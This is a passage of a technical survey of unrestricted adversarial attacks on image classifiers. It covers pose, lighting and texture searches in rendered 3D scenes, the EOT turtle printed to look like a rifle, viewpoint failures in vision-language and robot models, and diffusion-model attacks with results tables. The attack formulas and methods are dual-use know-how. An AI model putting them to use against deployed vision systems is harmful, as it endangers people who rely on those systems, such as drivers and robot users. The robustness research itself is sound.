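- Glitch grays the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the color channels within each.
- JPEG changes the compressed encoding.
- Gabor covers parts of the picture with patterned noise.
- Kaleidoscope overlays colored polygons.
- Pixel makes blocks of the picture coarser.
- Elastic is a version of Xiao and colleagues' warp.
- Snow adds snowflakes of varying brightness.

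Each attack is a function A(x, δ), where δ holds adjustable quantities such as the brightness of each snowflake. With full access to the model, PGD uses gradients to search for the worst δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. When δ holds thousands of quantities, this is far more effective than random search. In one comparison, accuracy was 74.1% under random search with 1,000 tries per picture and 7.2% under gradient search.

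The defender may not train on the eight core attacks. The score, UA2, is the average accuracy over these attacks at medium strength. To check the labels, Kaufmann and colleagues showed attacked pictures to people, who chose the right label for 91.2% of them, compared with 95.4% of unaltered pictures. The Glitch attack was the exception, at 80.2%.

The table shows some of the results. The column for the worst attack gives the lowest of each model's eight accuracies.

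| Model | Unaltered | l_infinity of 4/255 | UA2 | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, l_infinity training | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, l_2 training | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, l_infinity training | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

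Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that l_p robustness is related to unforeseen robustness but distinct from it. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network without adversarial training, has no l_infinity robustness but a higher UA2 than either defended ResNet-50. DINOv2, which learned its features from a very large set of unlabeled images, has the highest UA2.

The averages overstate robustness, however, because an attacker would choose the attack that works best. The column for the worst attack is therefore an upper limit on accuracy against someone who can use all eight. The l_2-trained ResNet-50 averages 13.9% but gets only 0.3% right under Kaleidoscope. DINOv2's 15.3% under l_infinity attack also fell to 0.0% when Kaufmann and colleagues replaced PGD with stronger attacks from AutoAttack. The eight core attacks also use plain PGD, so DINOv2's UA2 may be too high for the same reason.

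Some training methods did better than plain l_p training. On a CIFAR-10 version of the test, a method that learns noise to cover several l_p norms at once scored 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for l_infinity training. Combining l_infinity training with PixMix, which mixes other images into the training images, raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1%. Generated training data also helped, and networks trained on about a thousand times as many images reached 51%.

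### Whether many budgets add up to none

All these attacks have limits. Engstrom and colleagues limit rotations to 30°, ImageNet-UA limits δ, and perceptual training limits the distance between activations. A model that withstands every rotation up to 30° may still fail at 35°. But evaluators can't just remove the limits, because the correct label may change (a 6 turned upside down is a 9). Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their threat model covers only changes people cannot see, whereas an unrestricted attacker could also add a visible patch to the image.

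Researchers can still reasonably hope that enough varied attacks will together approximate an unrestricted attacker. As with small perturbations, a model that fails under any one of these attacks also fails against an attacker who can submit any image. Adding an attack can lower but never raise the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack. If that share stopped falling as researchers added very different attacks, that would be some evidence that few weaknesses remained.

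The results so far show no such leveling off. The network trained on all four of Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks classified 21.4% of images correctly under those four and 1.1% under the perceptual attack. Attackers can also combine changes. When Engstrom and colleagues added small pixel perturbations to rotations and shifts, the accuracy losses roughly added up, so testing each change separately underestimates the damage.

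Perceptual training can protect a network against attacks it was never trained on, but its advantage over l_2 training depends on which attacks are used. Averaged over the five attacks on the 100-class data, the best perceptually trained network got 46.4% right and the l_2-trained one 39.5%, a lead of about 7 points. On the eight attacks of ImageNet-UA, with the same 100 classes, Kaufmann and colleagues measured 26.2% for perceptual training and 25.0% for the best of their l_2-trained networks, a lead of 1.2 points. The lead may be smaller partly because their l_2 baseline was stronger.

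## Searching rendered 3D scenes for failures

Rotating a photograph of a bus never shows its underside. To test a classifier on a bus seen from below or lying on its side, a tester needs either a new photograph or a 3D model and a renderer. A renderer is a program that computes a picture from a description of a scene, which lists each object's shape, surface and position, along with the lights, camera and background. Because the tester chooses what to put in the scene, a school bus has the correct label "school bus" from every side, and nobody has to label each picture.

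In this section, θ stands for the adjustable quantities of the scene, not for the model's parameters. With Θ as their permitted range, f as the classifier and y as the object's class, the tester looks for

some θ in Θ with f(render(θ)) ≠ y.

Most methods search for failures by maximizing the classifier's loss on render(θ). Each entry of θ is a physical quantity, such as an angle or the brightness of a lamp, and a small change to it can alter most of the pixels. The search therefore does not use pixel distance. When it succeeds, the tester also learns the physical conditions under which the classifier failed, which pixel noise does not show.

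### Search methods

Random search draws values of θ and keeps those that make the classifier fail. It requires only the classifier's outputs and works well when θ has few entries, such as the six that describe an object's pose (three for position and three for rotation).

Finite differences add a sense of direction. The tester renders the scene with one entry slightly higher and slightly lower, and estimates the slope of the loss L as

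∂L/∂θᵢ ≈ [L(θᵢ + h/2) − L(θᵢ − h/2)] / h.

This takes two renderings per entry at every step. That is manageable for a pose, but searching over the shape of an object with 10,000 surface points, each with three coordinates, would take 60,000 renderings per step.

A differentiable renderer avoids this problem by computing the derivative of the picture I with respect to the scene parameters θ. The chain rule then gives ∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂I · ∂I/∂θ, where the first factor comes from the network and the second from the renderer. But when an object's edge moves across a pixel, the pixel's color jumps from the object's color to the background's, and a jump has no derivative. Differentiable renderers either approximate the jump with a gradual transition or ignore it.

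In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) compared the three methods on 30 objects. For each object, they picked 50 wrong labels and searched for poses that would make Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, give each one. Every search started from the best of a batch of random poses. The median success rate was 78% for random search, 92% for finite differences and 32% for a differentiable renderer. The last figure isn't strictly comparable because that renderer produced slightly different pictures, but its gradients were also noisy. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments with flat rotations, gradient search did worse than ten random guesses. Finite differences probably did much better here partly because the searches started from good poses.

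Later work often uses an evolution strategy called CMA-ES. It draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, shifts the distribution toward the ones that raise the loss most, and repeats. Like random search, it needs no gradients.

### Unusual poses

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 3D models and kept the best 30, all from ImageNet classes relevant to traffic, such as school buses, fire engines and street signs. In 36 ordinary views of each object, Inception-v3 was right 83.2% of the time, slightly more often than on ImageNet photographs. The researchers then placed each object at random positions and rotations against a plain gray background. For the median object, the network classified only 3.09% of these pictures correctly.

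Even poses that the network recognized were close to ones it got wrong. From these poses, the smallest rotation that caused a mistake was typically about 8° when the object tipped forward or backward, 9° when it tipped sideways and 10° when it turned around its vertical axis.

The 3.09% doesn't measure how much worse the network is than a person, because some objects were very small, partly cut off or turned to an uninformative side. The sampling only required the object's center to lie within the frame. Alcorn and colleagues say that assigning a class to an arbitrary pose is an ill-posed task. But many of the misclassified pictures are clear to people, and the researchers also found real photographs of overturned vehicles and other strange views that the network got wrong. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats such pose changes as a separate threat model, in which the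 attacker may change the pose by any amount.

The paper's best-known result is that the failures transfer to other models. Of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with at least 90% confidence, AlexNet got 99.9% wrong and ResNet-50 got 99.4% wrong. The AlexNet figure is weak evidence of transfer, because AlexNet got 99.67% of all random poses of these objects wrong. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, is more informative. On 13 of the objects, YOLOv3 recognized 24.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, compared with 81.0% of the poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence.

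Adversarial training solved the problem only for the objects in the training set. After AlexNet trained on the ImageNet photographs and misclassified poses of the 30 objects, its error rate on random poses of those objects fell to 6.7%, but it was still 89.2% on seven other objects from the same classes.

### Failures within the training distribution

Alcorn and colleagues suspected that photographers' habits partly explained the failures, since people rarely photograph a bus from below. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) removed this bias by rendering the training data as well. They rendered about half a million pictures of objects from 11 categories, drawing the camera position and lighting uniformly from fixed ranges so that no direction was rarer than any other. The search for failures started from pictures that the network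 had classified correctly and stayed within the same ranges.

By changing the camera, CMA-ES found a failure for a ResNet-18 near 71% of the starting pictures, with an average change of 1.83% of the camera's range. Changing only the lighting succeeded for 42% of pictures, with an average change of 6.52%. The table compares the camera search with each network's ordinary accuracy on new pictures of the training objects.

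| Network | Accuracy on random views | Attack success rate, camera changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% |
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% |

Madan and colleagues conclude that such failures are widespread and arise because most pictures lie close to a true boundary between classes. But the networks were not very accurate. The ResNet-18 misclassified a quarter of random views, so it isn't surprising that a search found a mistake near most of the others. The attack success rate also tends to rise as ordinary accuracy falls. The experiment shows that unusual poses are not the only cause of failure, but it is weaker evidence about how a classifier that is right 99% of the time would perform.

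Highly accurate networks were tested on artificial data, where each input was a list of numbers from one of two clearly separate ranges. With 100 numbers per input, the search found a failure every time. Adding 20,000 of these failures to 100,000 training examples did not reduce this rate. With only 20 numbers, networks could become robust given enough data, though some did not when training started from different random parameters.

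### Objects that fool a classifier from any angle

An attacker who leaves an object in the street can't choose the angle from which a camera will view it. Early adversarial pictures often stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed, which suggested that real systems might not be at much risk. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, overcame this with expectation over transformation, or EOT. Their attack keeps an object's shape and searches for a surface texture x′ that maximizes

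E over t ~ T of [ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

Here x is the original texture, and t is a random transformation that renders the textured object with some rotation, camera distance, position and background. The first term favors textures that produce the target label on average over these views. The second penalizes visible differences from the original, measured by a color distance d that roughly matches human perception. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

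The gradient is easy to compute because, once the pose and other conditions are fixed, each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The rendering can therefore be written as t(x′) = Mx′ + b for some matrix M and background b. The algorithm averages the gradient over 40 views at each step and keeps replacing some of the views with new ones.

Athalye and colleagues tried this on ten 3D models, with 20 randomly chosen target labels for each. Averaged over the 200 resulting objects, Inception-v3 gave the target label in 83.4% of random views and the correct label in 1.1%. With the original textures, it gave the correct label in 68.8% of views.

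They then added camera noise, lighting changes and printing errors to T, printed two objects in color, and took 100 photographs of each from many sides. The network labeled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in two. It labeled the baseball "espresso", the target, in 59 photographs, gave another wrong label in 31 and was right in 10. The network classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

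Two objects and one classifier are a small sample, but they were enough to refute the idea that a moving camera protects against attack. The attack works only under conditions that T covers, and covering more conditions generally requires a more visible change to the texture.

### Lighting and shape

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, built a differentiable renderer to search over lighting and shape. They describe the light arriving from all directions as a sum of smooth patterns on a sphere, using 147 numbers. The sum has no sharp patterns, so the lighting stays fairly natural. To change the shape, the attack moves more than 10,000 points on the object's surface.

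Both attacks fooled a ResNet, and the resulting pictures also fooled other networks. For lighting, the success rate on those networks ranged from 43.5% on DenseNet to 81.2% on AlexNet. The lighting attack worked much better than the shape attack when the camera moved. A lighting pattern optimized for five views succeeded in 64.2% of the other views that the network had classified correctly under the original light. A shape optimized for five views succeeded in only 3.6% of other views.

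Liu and colleagues thought pixel budgets had no security motivation and wanted to replace them with limits on physical quantities, such as allowing no lighting coefficient to change by more than 0.1. This makes the pictures more natural, but the limit is still a perturbation budget, and it isn't tied to an attacker who controls the light. Alcorn and colleagues also object that the shape changes are so tiny that they amount to repainting the surface.

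The training experiment is more useful because Liu and colleagues tested the classifiers on real photographs. They trained the classifiers on CIFAR-100 and tested them on 500 photographs of oranges under projected patterns of light. Ordinary training gave 4.6% accuracy on the photographs. Adding 100 renderings with random lighting to the training data raised it to 40.4%, and adding 100 with adversarial lighting raised it to 65.8%. The CIFAR-100 test set did not reveal this difference, since all three kinds of training gave about 77% accuracy on it. Liu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it covers only one kind of fruit in one laboratory.

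### Viewpoints taken from photographs

Good 3D models are expensive to make. Dong and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, replaced them with neural radiance fields, networks that learn an object's appearance from photographs taken on many sides and can then render it from new ones. Their method looks for a whole distribution p of bad viewpoints v by maximizing

E over v ~ p of [ L(render(v), y) ] + λ · H(p).

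H(p) is the entropy of the distribution, which increases as the distribution spreads out. This term keeps the search from settling on a single view that may fail only because of a rendering flaw.

Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, tried to use the attack to train more robust models. *ViewFool* uses a single normal distribution, which can't cover separate regions of adversarial viewpoints, and they found that training against it leads to overfitting. It is also too slow to run throughout training. Their version uses a mixture of normal distributions to solve the inner maximization in Mądry and colleagues' formula, searching over viewpoints instead of pixel changes. An extended version, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), adds a test set of adversarial viewpoints called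 ImageNet-V+ and a method for certifying robustness within a range of viewpoints.

*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) applied viewpoint training to models that match pictures with text. For one version of OpenCLIP, an open model, accuracy rose from 37.1% to 59.5% on ImageNet-V+ and from 66.5% to 67.8% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A larger version rose from 53.2% to 69.8% on ImageNet-V+. Unlike networks trained against pixel perturbations, these models lost no ordinary accuracy. ImageNet-V+ is a fixed set of pictures, so the gain shows that the models handle known difficult viewpoints better, but a new search against the tuned models might still find others.

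### Checking renderings against photographs

A classifier may fail on a rendering just because the image doesn't look like a photograph. As a precaution, Alcorn and colleagues used only objects that the classifier recognized easily in a standard pose. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) did the same for its 92 object models, rendered in 27 lighting environments.

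A more direct check is to rebuild the scene physically. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a software tool in which a user loads 3D objects and backgrounds, chooses which properties may vary, and picks a search method. The tool renders the scenes, runs the model on them and shows where it fails. To test whether these failures also occur in real photographs, Leclerc and colleagues modeled a studio room and used the tool to find ten scenes for each of several objects, five that a ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it misclassified. They then recreated each scene in the actual room, using a phone app to help align the object, and photographed it.

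In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Because the scenes were evenly split between right and wrong, agreement would have been about 50% if results on the renderings did not predict results on the photographs. The 85% agreement is therefore good evidence that most of the failures were real. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are hard to reproduce.

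The tool can vary several properties at once, so it also finds failures that tests of one property at a time would miss. The network usually recognized an orange at double size, but not at that size against one mountain background. Replacing the surfaces of eight objects with animal skins cut accuracy by 90% to 95% on pictures that the network had classified correctly. But in these experiments, Leclerc and colleagues mostly measured average accuracy over random scenes and did not search for the worst case.

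The quality of the 3D model matters too. On a white background and in an easy pose, the network recognized the lemon in every rendering but the coffee mug in only 13.4% of them, although it recognized 42% of ImageNet's photographs of mugs. The network's low accuracy on the mug in other scenes may partly be due to this particular 3D model.

### Vision-language models and robots

Most of these classifiers are now old, and models that combine vision with language have learned from far more pictures. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single photograph and searches for poses that such models get wrong. The program cuts out the main object, reconstructs it in 3D, changes its rotation, position and size, and blends it back into the background. Six numbers define these changes, and CMA-ES searches for values that make the picture match its correct description poorly.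 On the resulting pictures, the recognition performance of OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 fell by 65% to 80%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, performed nearly 50% worse when describing the pictures or answering questions about them.

More recent evidence on general models is mixed. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested how well models judge the progress of a task from pictures, using example pictures taken from the same camera position or a different one. Most models did substantially worse when the view differed. GPT-5 lost much less. Its error score rose from 14.6 to 20.5, but its score for ordering the pictures correctly stayed at 89.4. The ordering score of a small model trained for the task fell from 84.0 to 67.8. These results suggest that stronger models are less affected by a change of view. However, the tests used fixed views without searching for the worst one, and judging progress is a different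 task from naming an object, so they do not show that a pose search against a leading model of 2026 would fail.

The weakness persists in models that control robots. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which moving the camera reduced success rates from over 90% to below 30%. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) trained models on simulated camera views spaced 15° apart in a half circle around the robot, then tested them on angles in between, so every test view was within 5° of a training view. GR00T N1.7, a recent robot model, still completed only 28.4% of tasks, and 38.4% with the paper's correction for camera position. As in a driving simulator, a robot can fail at any step of a long sequence, so not all of these failures come from misreading the picture. *InfiNoVA* (September 2026) still described sensitivity to viewpoint as a general limitation of such models.

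### Ambiguous views and missing causes

The label built into a scene names the object even when the picture doesn't show enough of it to recognize. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) gives the example of a painting viewed from an angle that hides its structure. If the view is almost edge-on, a person sees only a thin strip and couldn't name the object either. Under definition (b), a model's wrong label counts as a failure only if people recognize the object, so somebody has to check the pictures or restrict Θ to recognizable views. Ruan and colleagues restrict the pose in *AdvDreamer Unveils* for this reason, which leaves more extreme poses untested.

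Definition (c) doesn't require the object's name. But Alcorn and colleagues point out that a self-driving car must still estimate at least some properties of an unfamiliar object in its path to limit the damage.

A search may also exploit flaws in the renderer. When Ruan and colleagues optimized the pose alone, they often got distorted shapes and physically impossible scenes, which fooled the models for the wrong reason. To steer the search away from such scenes, they added a naturalness score from a model trained on 120,000 rated pictures. The scores agreed closely with human ratings, but the scoring model may still make mistakes.

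Finally, no search can find a cause that the scene description leaves out. Liu and colleagues' renderer has no shiny surfaces and no light reflected from one object onto another, and Madan and colleagues gave all objects the same plain material. Leclerc and colleagues found such a gap by accident. Their network did worse on the coffee mug when the inside was visible, and they suspected that this was because the mug had no coffee in it. So they wrote a new control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. The network gave the same label for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. Without that control, a search of every pose, background and camera position would not have shown that the label depends on what is in the mug.

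## Attacks that use generative models

A rendered scene has a reliable label, but someone has to build the scene. A generative model is a network that learns from a collection of pictures to produce new ones like them. An attacker can request a class and search the model's outputs for a picture that the classifier mislabels. The generator replaces the perturbation budget by limiting the search to pictures that look real and, if the generator works properly, show the requested class.

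With an ideal generator, an attacker could in principle list every unrestricted adversarial example for a classifier. Real generators can't produce every realistic picture, so a failed attack doesn't show that the classifier is safe. They also sometimes produce a picture of a different class from the one requested, so an attack may be counted as successful when the classifier was right.

### Pictures made from scratch

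The 2018 attack by Song and colleagues uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator turns a list of random numbers z into a picture, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these pictures from real ones. The generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. In this attack, the generator also receives a class label, and an auxiliary classifier c rewards it for pictures that match the label.

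During the attack, the generator g stays fixed and only z changes. To get a picture of class s that the target classifier f labels as t, the attack minimizes

−log f(t | g(z, s)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(s | g(z, s)).

The first term is low when f gives the label t with high probability. The second penalizes any of the m entries of z that moves more than ε from its random starting value zᵢ⁰. Without this penalty, the search might end at the same picture every time. The third is low when the auxiliary classifier c still classifies the picture as s, which helps only if c and f make different mistakes. On the MNIST digits, Song and colleagues removed the third term by setting λ₂ to 0, so only the generator and the closeness to the starting point were left to keep the picture in class s.

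The attack's first targets were two certified defenses on MNIST. These came with proofs that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could fool them on at most 35.0% and 5.8% of digits. The attack generated 10,000 images against each defense, and the defense misclassified all of them. Human workers confirmed that 86.6% and 88.8% of the images showed the intended digit. The proofs cover only small changes to existing digits, so they don't apply to these generated images.

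The attack also worked on adversarially trained networks, this time targeting a specific wrong label. The table compares it with PGD attacks on the same networks.

| Adversarially trained network | PGD within a budget | Generated pictures | Generated pictures with added pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network, MNIST digits | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| ResNet, house numbers (SVHN) | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
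| ResNet, male or female faces (CelebA) | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD figures aren't directly comparable, because they count any wrong label and allow only small changes. With its budget raised to 0.31, PGD succeeded 86.0% of the time against the first certified defense, but people shown an altered digit next to a real one picked out the altered one 92.9% of the time. For generated digits, they were right 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The generated digits therefore looked more natural than the altered ones, but people could often still tell them from real ones.

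Digits made to fool Mądry and colleagues' network mostly did not fool other networks. When no noise was added to the digits, an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture correctly classified 95.1% of the confirmed ones. So most of these digits were not hard to read, and the errors came from weaknesses of the attacked network.

### The workers' labels

The search kept only pictures that the classifier got wrong, so an automatic count would have given a success rate of 100%. The lower figures are the shares of these pictures that passed the human check. The check seems reliable, since the workers' majority vote matched the official label for 99.6% of ordinary MNIST digits.

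The generator was much less reliable for some classes than for others. Only 48.3% of the pictures meant to show a 1 passed the check in the attack on the first certified defense, and 57.3% passed in the attack on the second. For 8s, the figures were above 96%. All five workers agreed on only about half of the generated pictures, so some attacks counted as successes even though the workers disagreed about the label. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces because workers would find them easier to label than the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

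They also give a theoretical reason to trust the generator to produce the intended class. It turns a few numbers into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. For a random linear function, they prove a bound on how far the average output can move when every input changes slightly. The bound grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of outputs. A small change to z should therefore be more likely to make the classifier err than to make the generator produce the wrong class. But the proof assumes independent coefficients, which is a strong assumption for trained networks, and the extension to nonlinear functions is a conjecture. The results for the digit 1 show that the argument can't replace having people check the images.

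### Diffusion models

Most later attacks use diffusion models, which can produce detailed photographs. Training mixes a picture x₀ with random noise n at many different strengths:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n.

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases, so x₀ gradually disappears. A network learns to predict the noise n from xₜ. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little of it at each step. At any step, solving the equation for x₀ using the predicted noise gives an estimate of the finished picture.

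Several of these attacks use Stable Diffusion, which adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the picture called a latent code. A text prompt guides the process. DDIM, a deterministic method of removing noise, can also run approximately in reverse. Given a photograph, this inversion finds a noisy latent code from which the model can nearly reproduce it.

### Changing the latent code of a photograph

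*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (2023), known as ACA, searches for changes to this code:

1. Invert the photograph to get its noisy latent code.
2. Remove the noise and decode the result into a picture.
3. Run a surrogate classifier on the picture and find the change to the latent code that would raise its loss.
4. Make a small change in that direction and return to step 2.

Computing an exact gradient takes a lot of memory because it has to pass through every denoising step. ACA approximates the gradient by treating the effect of these steps as multiplication by a constant. DiffAttack, a similar method, changes the latent code only during the last few steps. It also disturbs the diffusion model's attention, which links words in the prompt to parts of the picture.

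*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) processes two linked copies of the latent code, which makes every step exactly reversible, so the program can recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. This cut memory use from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes. The attack also changes only the coarse structure of the latent code and penalizes visible differences from the original photograph.

All three are transfer attacks, which target models other than the surrogate. The table shows those models' average error rates on 1,000 ImageNet photographs after each attack. Without an attack, the eleven undefended models had an average error of 10.6%.

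| Surrogate | Models attacked | DiffAttack | ACA | IDATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ten undefended | 60.9% | 60.5% | 62.7% |
| Inception-v3 | Ten undefended | 34.6% | 36.7% | 37.6% |
| Swin-B | Ten undefended | 61.2% | 64.2% | 65.0% |
| Mixer-B | Ten undefended | 53.1% | 55.2% | 56.6% |
| Mixer-B | Four adversarially trained | 47.5% | 61.0% | 62.8% |

(The published averages for Inception-v3 are about five points higher because they include the surrogate itself.)

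The choice of surrogate matters far more than the choice of attack. IDATA leads ACA by at most 2.2 points, but its pictures stay much closer to the originals. It also holds up better against purification, which is meant to remove adversarial changes before a picture reaches the classifier. Four purification methods lowered its success rate on Mixer-B by an average of 6.2 points, compared with 15.7 for ACA and 18.1 for DiffAttack. In Pan and colleagues' own ablation, restricting the attack to coarse structure lowered the average success rate from 67.3% to 65.0%, although they claim that the restriction helps the attack transfer.

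All these methods have to fool a classifier while keeping the picture close to the original. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, treat these goals as conflicting preferences. An optimizer that pursues both at once can raise attack success by letting the picture deteriorate, which they describe as reward hacking. Their method, APA, therefore works in two stages. It first trains a small set of extra parameters on the input photograph, so that the diffusion model reproduces the photograph even when the latent code changes a little. It then searches for a change to the latent code, within a perturbation budget, that fools the surrogate classifier.

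APA uses the surrogate's feedback both on the finished picture and during the last denoising steps. To avoid overfitting to the surrogate, it averages gradients over blends of the finished picture with estimates from earlier steps. One version, APA-SG, uses ACA's approximate gradient, and another, APA-GC, computes the full gradient.

### Steering the denoising steps

An attacker can also leave the starting noise alone and push the picture toward a wrong label as the noise disappears. *AdvDiff* (2024) does this by adding guidance from the target classifier to the denoising process. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, give such attacks a probabilistic form. They draw the adversarial picture x from a distribution whose density is a product of two terms:

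p_adv(x | x_ori, t) ∝ p_vic(x | t) · p_dis(x | x_ori).

Here x_ori is the original picture and t is the wrong label the attacker wants. The victim term p_vic is proportional to exp(−c · L(x, t)), where L is the attacked classifier's loss for the label t. This term is high when the classifier is confident in t. The distance term p_dis is high when x resembles the original.

With c = 1 and cross-entropy loss, the victim term is proportional to the probability that the classifier gives to t. Suppose this probability is 0.9 for picture A and 0.001 for picture B, but the distance term is 100 times as high for B. The products are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, so the attack is nine times as likely to sample a picture from a small region around A as from an equally small region around B. A picture is therefore likely to be sampled only if both terms are reasonably high.

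The usual perturbation attack is a special case. If p_dis is a bell curve centered on the original, the negative logarithm of the product is a weighted sum of the squared l_2 distance and the classifier's loss, plus a constant. This is the kind of sum that Szegedy and colleagues minimized in 2013. Zhang and colleagues replace the bell curve with a generative model, which they obtain in either of two ways:

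- Train the model on many versions of the original that somebody considers equivalent, such as rotated, rescaled or slightly warped copies.
- Take a pretrained diffusion model and train it further on the single original picture, relying on what it already knows about how such objects can vary.

In the first option, people explicitly judge what counts as the same content when they pick the transformations, whereas in the second that judgment is implicit in the model.

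To sample from the product, the attack adjusts each denoising step. An ordinary step draws the next, slightly cleaner picture from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The attack estimates the finished picture, computes the direction g that would lower the loss for t, and moves the mean to

μ + (c/T) · Σ · g,

where T is the number of steps. Each step adds a small push toward the wrong label, and the later steps can turn these pushes into natural-looking detail.

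The product also explains why robust classifiers are a difficult case. The more closely a classifier's labels match people's, the more the victim term favors images that really belong to the target class. When Zhang and colleagues sampled from the victim term alone, an ordinary MNIST classifier produced blurred shapes, while an adversarially trained one produced clearly readable digits of the target class. With a robust classifier and an ordinary l_2 distance term, the samples showed traces of both the original digit and the target digit.

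### Starting from text, and querying the victim

Diffusion models can generate images from text, so an attack doesn't need an original photograph. *NatADiff* (2026) starts from noise and uses a prompt that names both the true class and the class the attacker wants. The resulting image has no original to compare it with, and its label comes from the prompt. *VENOM* (2025) also uses text to guide generation. In tests by Pan and colleagues, VENOM transferred better than IDATA to some models but worse on average.

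In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapt the steering method to an attacker who sees only the victim model's output probabilities. The attack inverts a photograph over the last five of 20 denoising steps. It then repeatedly makes small random changes to the latent code, decodes the results and queries the victim to find which changes lower its confidence in the correct label. It uses up to 120 queries at the start and after each of the five steps, for a maximum of 720 per picture.

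Two versions of the attack also change the prompt. One adds guidance at each denoising step toward the class that the victim model ranks second. If the victim model ranks "truck" second for a photograph of a van, the diffusion model makes the picture slightly more like a truck. The other, milder version uses extra queries to search for a small change to the numerical encoding of the original prompt.

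The table shows the average accuracy of eleven undefended and four adversarially trained models on ImageNet photographs after each attack. FID measures how much the statistics of a set of pictures differ from those of a reference set, so lower is better. The FID values come from the tests on undefended models.

| Attack | Access to the victim | Undefended models | Adversarially trained models | FID |
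|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 89.4% | 83.2% | 57.8 |
| DiffAttack | None | 39.4% | 43.9% | 65.4 |
| ACA | None | 38.6% | 35.4% | 64.8 |
| NatADiff | None | 34.3% | 34.5% | 66.1 |
| APA-SG | None | 28.0% | 26.0% | 65.2 |
| APA-GC | None | 17.7% | 16.5% | 72.0 |
| Query attack | Up to 720 queries | 12.1% | 9.6% | 59.6 |
| Query attack, guided toward the runner-up | Up to 725 queries | 6.1% | 5.5% | 67.4 |

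Adversarial training gave almost no protection against any of these attacks. However, the four defended models are variants of Inception networks from 2018 or earlier, so the results may not apply to the best current defenses. The query attack's advantage also comes partly from its threat model, since the transfer attacks don't query the target model. It still did much better than an older query attack that receives only the top label. The older attack left ResNet-50 with 37.9% accuracy after 360 queries, compared with 20.8% for the new one. Many of the older attack's images were so close to the classifier's decision boundary that saving them as ordinary image files restored the correct label.

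APA-GC was the strongest transfer attack, but it had the worst FID in the table. Chen and colleagues saw artifacts in its images, such as a distorted brick wall. Separating the two goals did not remove the conflict between them, at least in these tests, which were run by the developers of a rival attack.

### Natural pictures of the wrong class

The original label counts as correct in these accuracy figures. If an attack has changed a picture of a van into a picture of a truck, a classifier that answers "truck" is right but counts as fooled. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues had people label the pictures. They relied on automatic scores and a few printed examples.

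FID cannot detect a change of class. Suppose an attack replaced every photograph of a cat in a large collection with a real photograph of a dog, and every dog with a cat. The collection's statistics would hardly change, so FID would be excellent, and a perfect classifier would score 0% against the old labels. A score that compares each picture with its original, such as the perceptual distance LPIPS, would detect this swap. But when classes differ only in detail, a low distance doesn't guarantee that the original label is still correct. Pan and colleagues also attacked classifiers for 200 bird species and reported an 84.0% success rate on undefended models, which had a 22.4% error rate without an attack. A slight change to a bird's markings could make another species the right answer, and most people could not tell that it had.

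Guidance toward the runner-up class carries the same risk. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strong guidance can introduce features of that class. In a toy test on points drawn from three known distributions, guidance fooled the victim in all 100 runs, compared with 10 without it. Because the distributions were known, they could have calculated whether each altered point still most likely belonged to its original class, but they report only how often the victim was fooled.

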